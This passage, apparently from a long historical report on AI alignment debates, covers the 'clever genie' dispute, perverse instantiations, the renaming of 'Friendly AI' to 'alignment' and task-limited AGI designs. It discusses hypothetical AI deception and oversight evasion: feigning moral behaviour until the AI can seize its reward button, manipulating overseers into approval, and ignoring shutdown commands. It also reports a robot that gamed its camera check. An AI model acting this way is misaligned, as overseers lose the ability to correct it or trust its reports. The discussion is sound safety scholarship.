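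5. As the seed improves itself, it keeps the goal it started with.
6. The mature machine will therefore know what its programmers meant and pursue something else.

Human behavior gives good support for the first two premises. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. One commenter gave the example that nobody stops being hungry after working out that eating wouldn't serve the purpose hunger evolved to serve. A con artist understands his victim very well, and Kruel's boxed AI might be in the same position, since it has to know the guard's values to exploit them.

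These cases show that a mind can understand a purpose without adopting it. Bensinger did not think that every mind must be built that way, and the cases do not show it. He said that if programmers could make a machine care about their true intentions, they would have solved the problem of Friendly AI. This answers the reader who wanted to say "in the way that I mean", because those words help only if the machine already has the goal of following them.

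### Loosemore's reply

Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered an argument he never made, that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to be dangerous. Loosemore accepted that the machine would understand. He objected that the predicted machine would behave incoherently in one area, the dopamine drip, and brilliantly in every other, including its struggle with the people trying to switch it off. He thought anyone who predicted this combination should explain how it could arise.

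In the later paper, Loosemore called the assumption he was attacking "the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He reasoned that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. Its programmers would also tell it that the drip was a design error. If it went ahead, it would be treating its conclusion as certain despite knowing that its conclusions are uncertain. He took the "literalness" of the Golem Genie as a clear statement of this doctrine, and argued that a system with such a central contradiction would never become superintelligent.

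Several readers answered that Loosemore had confused beliefs with goals. The Nanny can listen to the protests, accept that its programmers regret what they wrote, and revise every belief it has about them. None of this gives it a reason to stop, because its goal is happiness as its code defines it, and the protests are not evidence about that. One reader suggested "goal infallibility" as a better name for what he had in mind.

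Loosemore replied that carrying on in this way was exactly what he meant by the doctrine. Another reader then pointed out that his paper seemed to describe two machines: one that does something foolish because it thinks its conclusion is correct, and one that knows the plan is foolish but has to carry it out anyway. "Infallibility" describes the first much better. Loosemore said he had always meant something close to the second, but then his argument about contradiction is much weaker, because a machine can know that somebody else wanted a different result without contradicting itself.

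He made a stronger case about how the machine stores its goal, which matters more than how intelligent it is. A reader compared two equally intelligent Nannies. The first aims to make human brain chemistry resemble some training data, so remarks about "true happiness" are irrelevant to it. The second aims to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. It can discover that it misunderstood them and change course, although no argument will convince it to listen to anyone else. Muehlhauser and Helm had blurred this difference when they wrote that the genie "recognizes only precise specifications", which could mean either that it fails to understand anything else or that it understands but does not act on it.

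Bensinger's third premise rules out the second Nanny. If programmers must fix the goal while the machine is still too simple to understand speech, they cannot write a goal that relies on its understanding; as he put it, "Time doesn't work that way." But this reasoning holds only if the machine gets its goal before it understands people. If it could learn what people mean first, programmers could use that learning to define the goal. This possibility is why the argument started again when language models appeared.

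### Checking with the programmers

Bensinger gave several reasons for the fourth premise. Working out what a person means from the state of their brain may be thousands of separate problems, with no single method that solves them all. If there were such a method, it might first require a theory of human preferences, and then asking the machine to follow the meaning of "be friendly" would be at least as hard as programming friendliness directly. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a worse possibility from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1984 that people's goals are ambiguous. A machine cannot recover exactly what someone meant if the person had not decided it.

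Loosemore proposed something simpler, which he called checking code. Before the machine acts, a separate part of its program compares the plan with what the programmers now say they want, and stops the machine if the two disagree. He noted that in 2011 Yudkowsky had called something like this an extremely good idea. Yudkowsky went on to warn that if the machine preferred to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with the code, it might do that better by rewiring their brains than by changing the code. Loosemore asked why the machine would not have checked with the programmers first.

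The answer to his question depends on how the check works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine gets 100 points for filling the galaxy with smiley faces, 10 for an ordinary useful job, and 50 for the programmers' approval. Doing the ordinary job with their honest approval scores 60. Rewiring them to approve and then making the smiley faces scores 150. If approval only adds points, the machine will choose rewiring. But if it isn't allowed to act without approval, it has to ask before it rewires anybody, and the programmers will refuse.

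Yudkowsky's warning applies to the first design and Loosemore's question to the second. The second is safer, but the programmers still have to define what counts as an action and what counts as approval. Talking to them must count as an action, or the machine could, without permission, talk them into agreeing. It must also tell them whatever would change their minds, which again requires it to know what they care about. These requirements make the check much harder to build than Loosemore implied, but Yudkowsky's example does not show that it must fail.

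Loosemore also wanted to replace the whole design. He thought his opponents were picturing a machine that reasons by strict logic from explicit goal statements. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to each other until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single goal statement could cause a disaster. He counted about seven billion people as working general intelligences of this type, and found none of the logical type.

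In the comments, Loosemore argued that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently before such a machine chose something monstrous. This is reassuring only if the failures are independent. If each of 1,000 constraints has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that more than half are wrong at once is then practically zero, but if they all came from the same faulty source, they might all be wrong together 10% of the time. Loosemore's examples of the safe design were people, and a critic in the same thread observed that some people have sincerely favoured forced sterilization and human extinction. That is a fair point, although most people would reject both, and Loosemore would presumably say he was relying on that.

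### Would the machine change its goal?

The fifth premise is that the machine keeps the goal it began with. Loosemore instead expected that if a logical machine discovered the contradiction in its design, it would recommend a redesign long before anyone gave it access to dopamine. One reader asked him why a machine built to maximize a quantity called B001 would change itself to maximize B002 on learning that its designers preferred B002, since the change would be a mistake by the standard of B001.

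This reply assumes that the machine judges every change by its present goal. Other readers objected that goal stability depends on the design and that MIRI was treating one kind of design as the rule. People's goals do change, sometimes because of an argument and sometimes for no reason. But an unstable goal would not help much by itself, since it could drift towards anything. To end up with the goals its programmers intended, the machine would need a design that favours them, and Bensinger was asking how to build that in.

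The word "intelligence" caused some of the disagreement. Muehlhauser and Helm preferred "machine superoptimizer" because they thought people associate intelligence with good qualities. J. Storrs Hall, for example, expected machines to be more moral than people, partly because criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that the correlation is evidence about human brains and societies, and very little evidence about machines.

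*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a later forum post, uses the ambiguity to challenge the whole case for existential risk, or "xrisk", from AI. The case combines the claim that a superintelligence beyond human control is possible with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. According to the post, the first claim assumes general intelligence, while the second assumes only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If "intelligence" has a different meaning in each claim, the two cannot be combined into a valid argument.

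A defender could use the instrumental sense throughout. The first claim would then be that skill at finding means, including predicting and manipulating people, could be enough to escape human control. That is less obvious than the original claim and needs its own evidence. A critic who uses the general sense throughout must also show that an agent able to think about its goals would give them up, since the ability alone does not guarantee this. Parents, for example, can reflect for years on why parents love their children and still love their own.

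### How would anyone notice?

Loosemore also made an argument that did not depend on the meaning of "intelligence". He argued that a machine capable of something as mad as the dopamine drip must have made similar mistakes throughout its development, and he thought these would have kept it from ever becoming powerful.

This argument is convincing about a machine that reasons badly in general, but less so about one with a bad goal, because a bad goal need not make it worse at physics or negotiation. According to a comment under Bensinger's essay, a reward button like the one in Yudkowsky's 2004 example works well as long as the machine cannot outwit its owner. The machine behaves morally because that gets the button pressed, and the owner concludes that the training is working. Once the machine is clever enough, it has a reason to claim that it has become moral, until it can take the reward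 for itself. Its goal never changed, so the owner could not have inferred that goal from its early good behaviour.

Engineers would still have years to examine the machine and change the design, and a weak machine might hide its goal poorly. Neither side had a system to examine, so they could only speculate about what programmers would notice. The discussion was also bad-tempered, and each side often answered arguments the other had not made.

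### Can anyone give a computer a wish?

The LessWrong post "Genies and wishes in the context of computer science" argues that the genie comparison misrepresents how software works. Its first part, *Using computers to find a cure*, imagines typing "cure cancer" into a very powerful optimiser and getting an error message. The optimiser has no goal, and none can be defined until a programmer supplies a domain, meaning the set of things the optimiser can vary and measure.

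The programmer would begin with a crude model of human cells and let the optimiser vary the chemicals in it. A possible measure of success is:

score = (share of cancer cells disrupted) × (share of healthy cells left intact)

A drug that disrupts 90% of the cancer cells and leaves 95% of the healthy ones intact scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A poison that destroys every cell scores 1 × 0 = 0. The optimiser cannot choose to cure cancer by killing everyone with a missile, because the model contains cells and chemicals but no missiles. It could easily find a drug that works in the model and fails in a patient, but the *Arabian Nights* would not help anyone predict that. *Using computers to find a cure* recommends the *Terminator* films as a better guide, since the computer in them had nuclear weapons in its domain.

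By contrast, a machine that could take a spoken wish would have to explain the sound by the movements of someone's mouth, and those movements by what the person was thinking. A person who says "cure cancer" isn't thinking of killing everyone, so to find that possibility the machine would have to do separate, difficult work that understanding the request doesn't require. A genie that follows the words and misses the meaning would therefore be harder to build than a helpful one, although it seems easier. The author thought that the distinction between what people say and what they mean was mostly useful to people who want an excuse.

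Another reader argued similarly that even the literal meaning of a sentence depends heavily on context, so it would be strange to build a machine that used all of that context except the part that mattered.

This is an effective criticism of stories in which a genie mishears a sentence. But as one commenter pointed out, Yudkowsky's pump does not take sentences. The user enters a measure, and the mistake in the story is in that measure. When programmers say that a computer does what they "tell" it, they mean that it does what they put in the program. Another commenter asked how the author would build a machine to deliver cures to everyone who needed them, which requires a domain much larger than a cell. The author replied that programmers would first build and inspect the model of the world, then test plans inside it, where mistakes do little harm. Nobody would specify a goal if doing so took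 more work than achieving it some other way.

Some goals may have large effects and still be short to write down. A commenter suggested asking a machine to prove a theorem, "possibly using resources from the external world", with a simple mathematical description of which worlds are likely, so that no one would have to define happiness or health. The author thought that such a machine would need impossible amounts of computing power and would probably tamper with its proof checker before it did any mathematics. The author expected programmers to choose restricted models because they are much faster, and expected the restrictions to remove most of the strange plans too. That expectation is reasonable for a tool that finds drugs, but it does not cover programmers who want a machine to act in the world at large.

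### Bostrom's perverse instantiations

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave these stories a technical vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A "perverse instantiation" is a way of satisfying a machine's final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers who wrote it. His examples are familiar in kind:

| Final goal | Perverse instantiation |
|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles |
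| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| Make us happy | Implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains |

The second goal is an attempt to repair the first, much as the user of the Outcome Pump tried to forbid explosions. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, concludes that people should fear perverse instantiations even of a goal that looks good to them. Bostrom also took Bensinger's side. He wrote that the AI may well understand that its programmers meant something else, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would care about their intentions only as a means to its goal, for example to pretend to share them until it no longer needed to.

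He described another failure, "infrastructure profusion", that requires no odd reading of the goal. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After it has apparently made ten, it may be 99.99% sure that they exist, and counting them again might raise this to 99.999%. Since nothing else has any value to the machine, it keeps building better instruments and more computers indefinitely to check the count. Commenters on *Using computers to find a cure* had found the same problem in the theorem-proving machine, which could never be perfectly certain that its proof was correct.

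Programmers could weaken this incentive by making 99% certainty good enough or by penalizing the machine for using resources. The example therefore depends on a goal for which more certainty is always better and using resources carries no penalty. It is still instructive because ten paperclips sounds like a modest wish, and the person making it would probably not think of either precaution.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

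Bostrom also sorted possible superintelligences by the work they do. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term aims. A tool is meant to be ordinary software, with no goals of its own. His "genie" need not take commands literally or be malicious, because he uses the word to describe how the machine receives its work.

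Bostrom thought the difference between a genie and a sovereign was smaller than it seems. He said people should want a genie to follow the spirit of a command, as an excellent butler would. Such a genie could predict most of its commands, so it is unclear what anyone would gain by making it wait for them. A sovereign could have the goal of obeying the commands people would have given to a genie, and it would then behave almost exactly like one.

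Bostrom also doubted that being able to give a new command made the genie much safer. A command to stop works only if the genie still wants to obey commands. If something has gone badly wrong and finishing the previous job has become its final goal, it will ignore the new command. Bostrom considered a genie that shows its user a preview of the likely results and asks for confirmation, much as the reader had suggested in answer to Yudkowsky. He saw this as a useful precaution, but a sovereign could offer the same preview.

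They differ, on his account, in which precautions people can take. People can put an oracle in a box and limit it to answering questions. A genie has to act in the world, so it is harder to box, but its builders might still give it "domesticity", a motive to keep its activities and effects small. He thought neither method suits a sovereign, whose purpose is to have large effects without supervision, so its builders have to get its values right. A genie's builders might survive some mistakes if the limits work, so the safety comes from those limits rather than from the genie's habit of waiting for orders.

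Tools appear to avoid the problem, because a program with no goals has no reason to resist or deceive anyone. Bostrom answered that a tool powerful enough to solve hard problems would probably have to search for solutions, and a search can find something its user never considered. In one experiment he cited, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without the capacitor it would normally contain. The winning design seemed unable to work, but it was acting as a simple radio receiver, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

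The algorithm understood neither the researchers nor radios, so the case resembles the Outcome Pump more than the machine Loosemore was arguing about. A search that did understand the researchers would have rejected the radio only if its measure of success took that understanding into account.

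## How "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI", 2014–2016

During the dispute over the clever genie, MIRI still called its goal "Friendly AI". It dropped that name in the autumn of 2014, and by 2016 it was calling the problem "AI alignment". Drafts and announcements date the change fairly precisely. It is much less certain who thought of the new word, because the people involved remember its origin differently and nobody has published a record of the conversation in which it may have come up.

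### October to December 2014

On 18 October 2014 MIRI announced "Corrigibility", a paper about AI systems that cooperate when people try to correct them or switch them off. In the announcement, *New paper* (2014), MIRI called corrigibility "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". Three of the paper's four authors belonged to what MIRI called its "Friendly AI research team". The paper's abstract does not contain the word "alignment" in any form.

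MIRI was writing a research agenda at about the same time. A staff member who later checked the drafts found that they used "Friendly AI" as of 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Some drafts from before the switch already had phrases like "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and earlier MIRI papers had occasionally described an AI as aligned with human values, as one wording among many.

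The agenda came out on 23 December as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of Friendly AI had concerned only what an AI does, so it might have included a machine with terrible goals that did only good because its builders had securely confined it. Under the new definition, that machine would not be aligned.

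MIRI quoted that definition in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) on the day of release, so its date is certain. Other wording in the agenda is harder to date. The surviving copy is probably a later revision, because it cites papers from 2015 and differs slightly from the passage MIRI quoted (a theoretical understanding is "necessary" in one and "important" in the other). The phrase "issues relevant to alignment in particular", which uses "alignment" by itself as a noun, may therefore have been added after December 2014.

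Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in "Of Myths and Moonshine", his reply to a November 2014 discussion called "The Myth of AI" on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on each other's essays. The reply probably appeared in the second half of that month. Edge's date of 14 November seems to belong to the discussion, and one LessWrong reader thought it a shame that Russell's reply had appeared much later than the others. Another reader shared the reply, describing the Edge article as "from earlier this month", in a thread where someone else mentioned that Amazon's Black Friday week had started.

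The day of the reply matters because MIRI's drafts had changed by the 20th. Someone at MIRI could have read the reply and changed the agenda within a few days, but the reply could just as easily have come after the change. The dates alone don't establish whether the reply or the agenda used the new name first.

### Who proposed the word?

According to the fullest account, which comes from MIRI's side, Russell and MIRI were both looking for a new name for "the Friendly AI problem" in 2014, now that the field was becoming established. Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began using it in public. In a shorter recollection, also from MIRI, Russell suggested the term before anyone had used it publicly. If he did suggest it in conversation, that would explain how the drafts could change without anyone at MIRI having seen the Edge reply.

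Both recollections date from years later. The person who gave the longer one had talked briefly with Yudkowsky beforehand, and advised readers to treat it with caution because Soares had skimmed it and thought it did not quite match his own memory. He did not say which part was wrong. The claim that Russell disliked "the control problem", Bostrom's name for the subject, looks doubtful because Russell put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book, though he may have changed his mind by then.

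The host of an event with Russell asked him about the name and reported that he denied coining it. Russell could still have suggested the word to MIRI after hearing it elsewhere. The host might also have asked about "AI alignment", a phrase that MIRI preferred and Russell seldom used. Because the exact question is not available, the denial is good evidence that Russell does not think he invented the term, but weak evidence about whether he recommended it.

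On Arbital, a site he helped start for explaining difficult subjects, Yudkowsky attributed the term "value alignment problem" to Russell, as a name for the main part of a larger problem. This claim is narrower than the one in MIRI's recollections because it covers the longer phrase, not the word "alignment" by itself.

A LessWrong commenter suggested that the phrase could have spread without any private conversation. In this account, Russell used it on Edge, Bensinger picked it up from there, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used it in 2016. This is plausible for the period after November 2014, but it does not easily explain the agenda, because MIRI had made the switch by 20 November and was using some of the language before then.

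In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares instead credit the "Corrigibility" paper with introducing the term "AI alignment problem". The dates make this unlikely, at least for the version that MIRI announced on 18 October, since the agenda drafts still used "Friendly AI" five days later. MIRI may have revised the paper before presenting it at a workshop in January 2015, but by then the agenda was already public. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper about the competing meanings of "AI alignment", lists the agenda, but not "Corrigibility", among the earliest uses of the term. Yudkowsky and Soares may have confused the two documents, since Soares and Fallenstein worked on both that autumn and MIRI presented "Corrigibility" as one of six papers supporting the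 agenda.

The origin of the word "corrigibility" is much better documented. In May 2014, in a discussion on Yudkowsky's Facebook page, Robert Miles suggested calling the idea "corrigible reasoning". People still disagreed later about who deserved the credit, until someone linked to the comment. A LessWrong reader remembers Yudkowsky also asking on Facebook for a name for the whole field, but nobody has produced that post, and the reader may be remembering the discussion about corrigibility.

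Russell and MIRI knew of each other's work. The 2009 edition of Russell's textbook cited a paper by Yudkowsky and discussed Friendly AI. When a LessWrong reader asked in 2014 whether Russell had personally interacted with MIRI, another answered that he had. The project plan *Corrigibility in AI systems* lists Russell as principal investigator and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI as the other researcher. This contact makes the story of the conversation believable, and no other account explains the drafts as well. Russell probably did suggest "alignment" to MIRI in October or November 2014, but this conclusion depends on memory of the conversation.

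### Value alignment in 2002

Russell's denial is easier to accept because others had already written about "value alignment" between users and machines. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) began with the principal–agent problem from economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent with different values and has to arrange incentives so that the agent still serves the principal's aims. For example, a shop owner might pay the sales staff a commission.

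Shapiro and Schachter considered the case where the agent is a machine. Its designer can give it any incentives, but the machine may perceive and do so little that it cannot represent what the user cares about. They described this as the lack of a common problem frame. Suppose a delivery robot can measure only distance, time and its battery charge. No reward based on those three quantities can directly express the user's wish that it not wake the baby. The Outcome Pump had the same limitation, because its user had to express a wish through a photograph, a scan and a distance.

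They identified conditions that a user and a machine must meet before the user can trust the machine. They also gave a constructive proof that these conditions can always be created, meaning that the proof shows how to create them. Because the conditions are only necessary, meeting them does not guarantee that the user can trust the machine.

The work continued for a few years. In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine Icarus, a design for agents that choose between skills using a numerical utility model, with an interface that learns a user's preferences. A 2004 symposium paper stated the goal as "aligning agent held objective functions with human utility", which is very close to what Russell meant ten years later. It treated the risk of autonomous systems, which did not need to be superintelligent, as a communication problem. It held that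 if an agent had a better representation of the user's interests, its choices would have no unintended effects.

Russell may have gotten the phrase from this work, as the commenter who traced the term to Edge suggested. The same commenter noted that the 2002 paper had only 18 citations, and there is no evidence that Russell had read it. People in business had also long talked about aligning interests, so he could have arrived at "value alignment" on his own.

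The Language Log post *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025), by a linguist, compares the AI sense of "alignment" with one from sociology and mentions Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which a character's alignment is its moral outlook. The linguist found no reference to the sociological sense in a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, and presumed that Yudkowsky regarded "alignment" as an ordinary part of intellectual language.

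### Reasons for the change

In its account, MIRI says little about what was wrong with "Friendly AI", except that a field that was becoming "a Real Thing" needed a new term. A commenter on Language Log recalled that the name confused people because its meaning was so different from the ordinary one. That is easy to believe, because a polite chatbot is friendly in the ordinary sense, and Yudkowsky's definition did not require politeness.

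In 2014, a LessWrong reader suggested "AI value alignment problem" or "AI goal alignment problem" as better branding than "friendliness". The reader thought companies would soon own trading programs that modify themselves, and would want proof that a modified program still had the goal of making them money. The reader argued that these companies would be more interested in an institute that studied how to preserve an AI's goals than in one concerned with its "friendliness". There is no evidence that MIRI acted on the suggestion.

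Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that names like "control problem" can sound adversarial, as though a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and people had to wrestle with it. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares object that "AI control" sounds like making an AI that wants bad things and then forcing it to do good ones, whereas they wanted to create an AI that was friendly from the start. The same objection applies to genie stories in which a hostile spirit obeys only because a ring or a bottle compels it.

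Yudkowsky thought the term "AI safety" made good behaviour sound like an extra. He argued that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because making a bridge stay up is part of building it, and that pointing an AI in the right direction should likewise be part of building an AI. Christiano later recalled that "alignment" was meant to suggest this idea of pointing.

MIRI shortened Russell's "value alignment" to "alignment" because it did not want people to mistake one part of the problem, getting a machine to learn human values, for the whole of it. The staff member who explained this also found the longer phrase confusing because it could suggest that people and machines both have values and the task is to reconcile them, whereas Yudkowsky had usually used "values" only for what humanity truly prefers.

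These explanations all come from later texts, so they may include reasons people thought of after choosing the word. They are consistent with each other, though, and none of them mentions wishes or credits the genie posts with influencing the name.

The full phrase "AI alignment" came later. The 2014 LessWrong post that reprinted Russell's reply had "AI value alignment problem" in its title, according to a list of earlier posts in *Artificial Intelligence*, a LessWrong article on a later edition of his textbook. Jha and colleagues date "AI alignment" to around 2016, in work by Yudkowsky, by Christiano and by a group at MIRI. Yudkowsky's page on Arbital may date from 2015, as one forum user said, but Arbital pages carry no dates, and the oldest version anyone could point to was an edit from January 2017. The safest early date is therefore 2016, when Yudkowsky used the phrase in a talk at Stanford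 University.

MIRI had not entirely given up the longer term "value alignment" by 15 July 2016, when it announced that it was preparing a second agenda called "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". It dropped "Value" from the title when it released the paper as *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The abstract uses the term "AI alignment" and includes the question of how to ensure that learning systems behave in a way that is "aligned with the interests of the operators".

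Alignment is a relation between two things, as Jha and colleagues point out, so the word alone doesn't specify what an AI should be aligned with. In 2014 MIRI specified human interests in general, but within two years it had instead specified the system's operators. These targets would conflict if the operators of a powerful system wanted to rob everyone else, since only a system aligned with the operators would help them. "Friendly AI" had been a confusing name, but Yudkowsky at least defined it to mean that humans should benefit.

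### The word and the genie in one text

Russell's Edge reply is the earliest clear case of the new term and the old metaphor appearing together. He was answering people who thought that fears about AI depended on machines becoming conscious or evil. FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, quoted most of the reply on its website and presented it as describing its own position.

Russell wrote that the worry was simply "the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality depends on a utility function that people specify. That function may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", which are very hard to pin down. He concluded that researchers should change their field's aim from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

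Some LessWrong readers objected to the word "provably". One argued that no such proof could exist, since "human being" has no mathematical definition and people's values are not provably aligned with each other's either. If two people disagree, an AI cannot be perfectly aligned with both. Another replied that the AI could still pursue some combination of their values and satisfy each of them reasonably well, unless the conflict was severe. This is a good defence of "aligned" as a matter of degree, but not of "provably", because someone must first decide how much weight each person gets, and a proof about the machine would have to assume that decision.

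Russell wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, he warned, the result may be very bad. He called this essentially the old story of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

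In an invented example, a factory and a town share ten units of water a day. The factory gets f units and the town gets t, so f + t = 10 and neither can be negative. A machine divides the water to maximize the factory's output, which equals f. This objective depends on f but not on t. The machine still sets t to 0, and f to 10, because each unit the town keeps reduces the factory's output by one unit.

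The harm depends on the fixed total. Russell calls variables like t "unconstrained", meaning that the objective does not include them, but t matters here because a constraint ties it to f. If the town had its own well, the water level in it would not affect the objective, so the machine would gain nothing by emptying it. The result also depends on exactly what the machine maximizes. In the table, any water the factory does not take goes to the town.

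| The machine maximizes | Factory | Town |
|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 |
| f, with 4 units reserved for the town | 6 | 4 |
| 12f − f², because extra water costs more and more to use | 6 | 4 |
| f × t, because the factory needs workers from the town | 5 | 5 |
| f + 0.99t | 10 | 0 |
| √f + 0.99√t | 5.05 | 4.95 |

Russell's claim fails when each extra unit of water costs more to use than the last. The objective, 12f − f², has no term for the town, but it is highest at f = 6, so the machine stops there and the town keeps four units. Nobody planned to leave the town that water, and if the factory found a cheaper way to use water, it would take more.

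If the factory needs workers, the town's water affects output, so t is no longer an omitted variable. The machine still doesn't value the town for its own sake. It gives the town five units because that split maximizes production, and if robots replaced the workers, it would again give the town nothing.

A reserve of four units protects the town only if someone specifies it. The machine will then give the town exactly four units, with nothing extra for a hot day. If a wetland draws on the same supply and nobody has reserved water for it, the wetland gets none. The exceptions to the Outcome Pump wish had the same weakness, because they protected only what the wisher had thought to include.

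A reader of Russell's reply proposed that one rule could cover everything if it barred the AI from doing anything to people or their property without their permission. This rule has the same problem as telling a machine not to "affect" anything. As another reader pointed out, even an AI that only thinks uses a little electricity from a grid other people depend on.

Russell wrote "often", so the exceptions don't refute him. They show that leaving something out is dangerous when it competes with what the machine is counting, the machine keeps gaining from a little more, and the machine can take everything that is left. Another reader observed that any fast enough optimiser poses this problem, so it isn't strictly about AI. A water company with a badly written contract could also dry out the town, though probably more slowly than a machine would.

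The comparison also helps explain some of the old tales. Midas gains gold by losing food, just as the factory gains at the town's expense. This kind of competition cannot explain the accident in "The Monkey's Paw", because the £200 did not require the son's death. If Russell meant Aladdin's genie, the genie in the lamp is an odd choice, because it mostly does what its master wants.

Soares later made a similar point with the sorcerer's apprentice. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Mickey Mouse programs a broom to fill a cauldron. Mickey's values assign 1 point to a full cauldron and 0 to an empty one, but also −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed and +0.2 if it's funny. The broom's objective includes only the cauldron.

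Adding the missing terms would not be enough if Mickey got the numbers wrong. In another text on Edge, Russell wrote that nobody yet understood the extent to which better decision-making might increase the danger of small errors in value alignment. In the last two rows of the table, the machine counts a unit of water for the town as 99% of a unit for the factory, though the two should count equally. When the machine adds up the units, the town loses all its water because of this small error, and a 1% error in the other direction would shut the factory. When each extra unit is worth less than the one before, as the square roots imply, the town loses only a twentieth of a unit.

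## Designs for an AI limited to safe tasks, 2014–2018

If small errors in a machine's values can do great harm, one response is to give the machine a more limited task. From 2014 to 2018, MIRI and a few other researchers tried to work out how an AI could do one difficult job, leave almost everything else alone and then stop. MIRI's writers wanted to build such a machine and called it a genie, a word from cautionary tales.

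An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes one that follows a series of orders from people, each limited enough to be completed with a bounded amount of effort. Arbital calls this a genie in Bostrom's sense, which doesn't imply that the AGI takes orders literally or is malicious.

A MIRI staff member later explained that the institute changed its target because the rise of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had persuaded it that nobody would settle the details of coherent extrapolated volition before powerful AI arrived. Under the new target, the first powerful AI would only have to stop other AIs from destroying the world, and people could work out the rest afterwards.

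A limited task also has technical advantages. The machine can ask its user questions along the way, and it needs only enough power for the job. A safe description of "cure cancer" would still be hard to write, but perhaps easier than a description of everything people value. Arbital described this as a possible reduction in difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is that a genie's users could be tempted to abuse their position with every order, while a sovereign's builders would face that temptation mainly during its construction.

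### Painting the cars pink

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) described a safe genie as one that people could ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It should not paint everything pink to be sure of including every car, fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or use cheaper white paint under a pink light. These examples are wish stories like his earlier ones, but he attached a research problem to each.

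One problem is conveying the goal. If the user shows a pink car to a camera and says "do this", the machine might try to get more pink pixels in front of the camera. In a comment on the page, Christiano described a real case he had heard about from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot was supposed to put a block in a slot, but it held the block far from the slot, in a position where the block appeared on camera to be inside. He thought the researchers had fixed this by adding information about the robot's joint positions.

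Yudkowsky also wanted machines to learn narrow categories. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer new cases. A machine that preferred the narrower category would make burritos similar to those it had seen, and would not first need to be shown a poisonous one to avoid. Likewise, the smiling faces in his 2004 example would stay on human heads.

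Christiano doubted that researchers should solve such problems one at a time. He preferred a machine that learned what its user would approve of, since a user would reject poison and large side effects. He also thought a genie that needed a human decision at every important step would soon be impractical. He proposed instead a "pseudo-genie", which usually predicts the user's orders and asks for a real one only occasionally. He argued that if the original genie is safe, the pseudo-genie can fail catastrophically only by predicting badly.

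Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted this but thought the argument relied too heavily on the word "badly". He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and the machine cannot. The first nine contain red balls, so the machine reasonably predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, but it contains white ones. Small errors could also add up. If a user makes a vital objection in about one round out of 100, silence is the best prediction for each round, but a machine that predicts silence every time misses the objection.

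The second example has a partial remedy. The pseudo-genie could draw each reply at random from its predictions, so that it objects in 1% of rounds. If the rounds are independent, it has a 63% chance of objecting at least once in 100 rounds. That is much better than never objecting, but hardly good enough if the objection is vital. The barrel example has no such remedy because the machine lacks the information, and Yudkowsky took this as the reason to keep people involved.

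### Grades of doing what is meant

The earlier dispute was about whether a machine would know and care what its user meant. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* treats this as a design choice that comes in degrees. Arbital's own examples concern a cancer patient, and the table marks the examples invented for this report.

| Grade | What the machine takes into account | Ordered to remove a patient's cancer |
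|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Only the task | The user has to veto plans that kill the patient |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | What people generally consider important | It seals the blood vessels it cuts, without a reminder |
| Do What You Know I Understood | What the user expects to happen | It reports that the patient will lose their voice, which the user did not expect (invented) |
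| Do What I Know I Mean | A psychological model of the user's preferences | It infers that the user wants the patient to be healthier |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | What more knowledge might change the user's mind about | It warns that a milder treatment exists (invented) |
| Extrapolated volition | What the user, or everyone, would ask for with the machine's intelligence | It might do something nobody had asked for (invented) |

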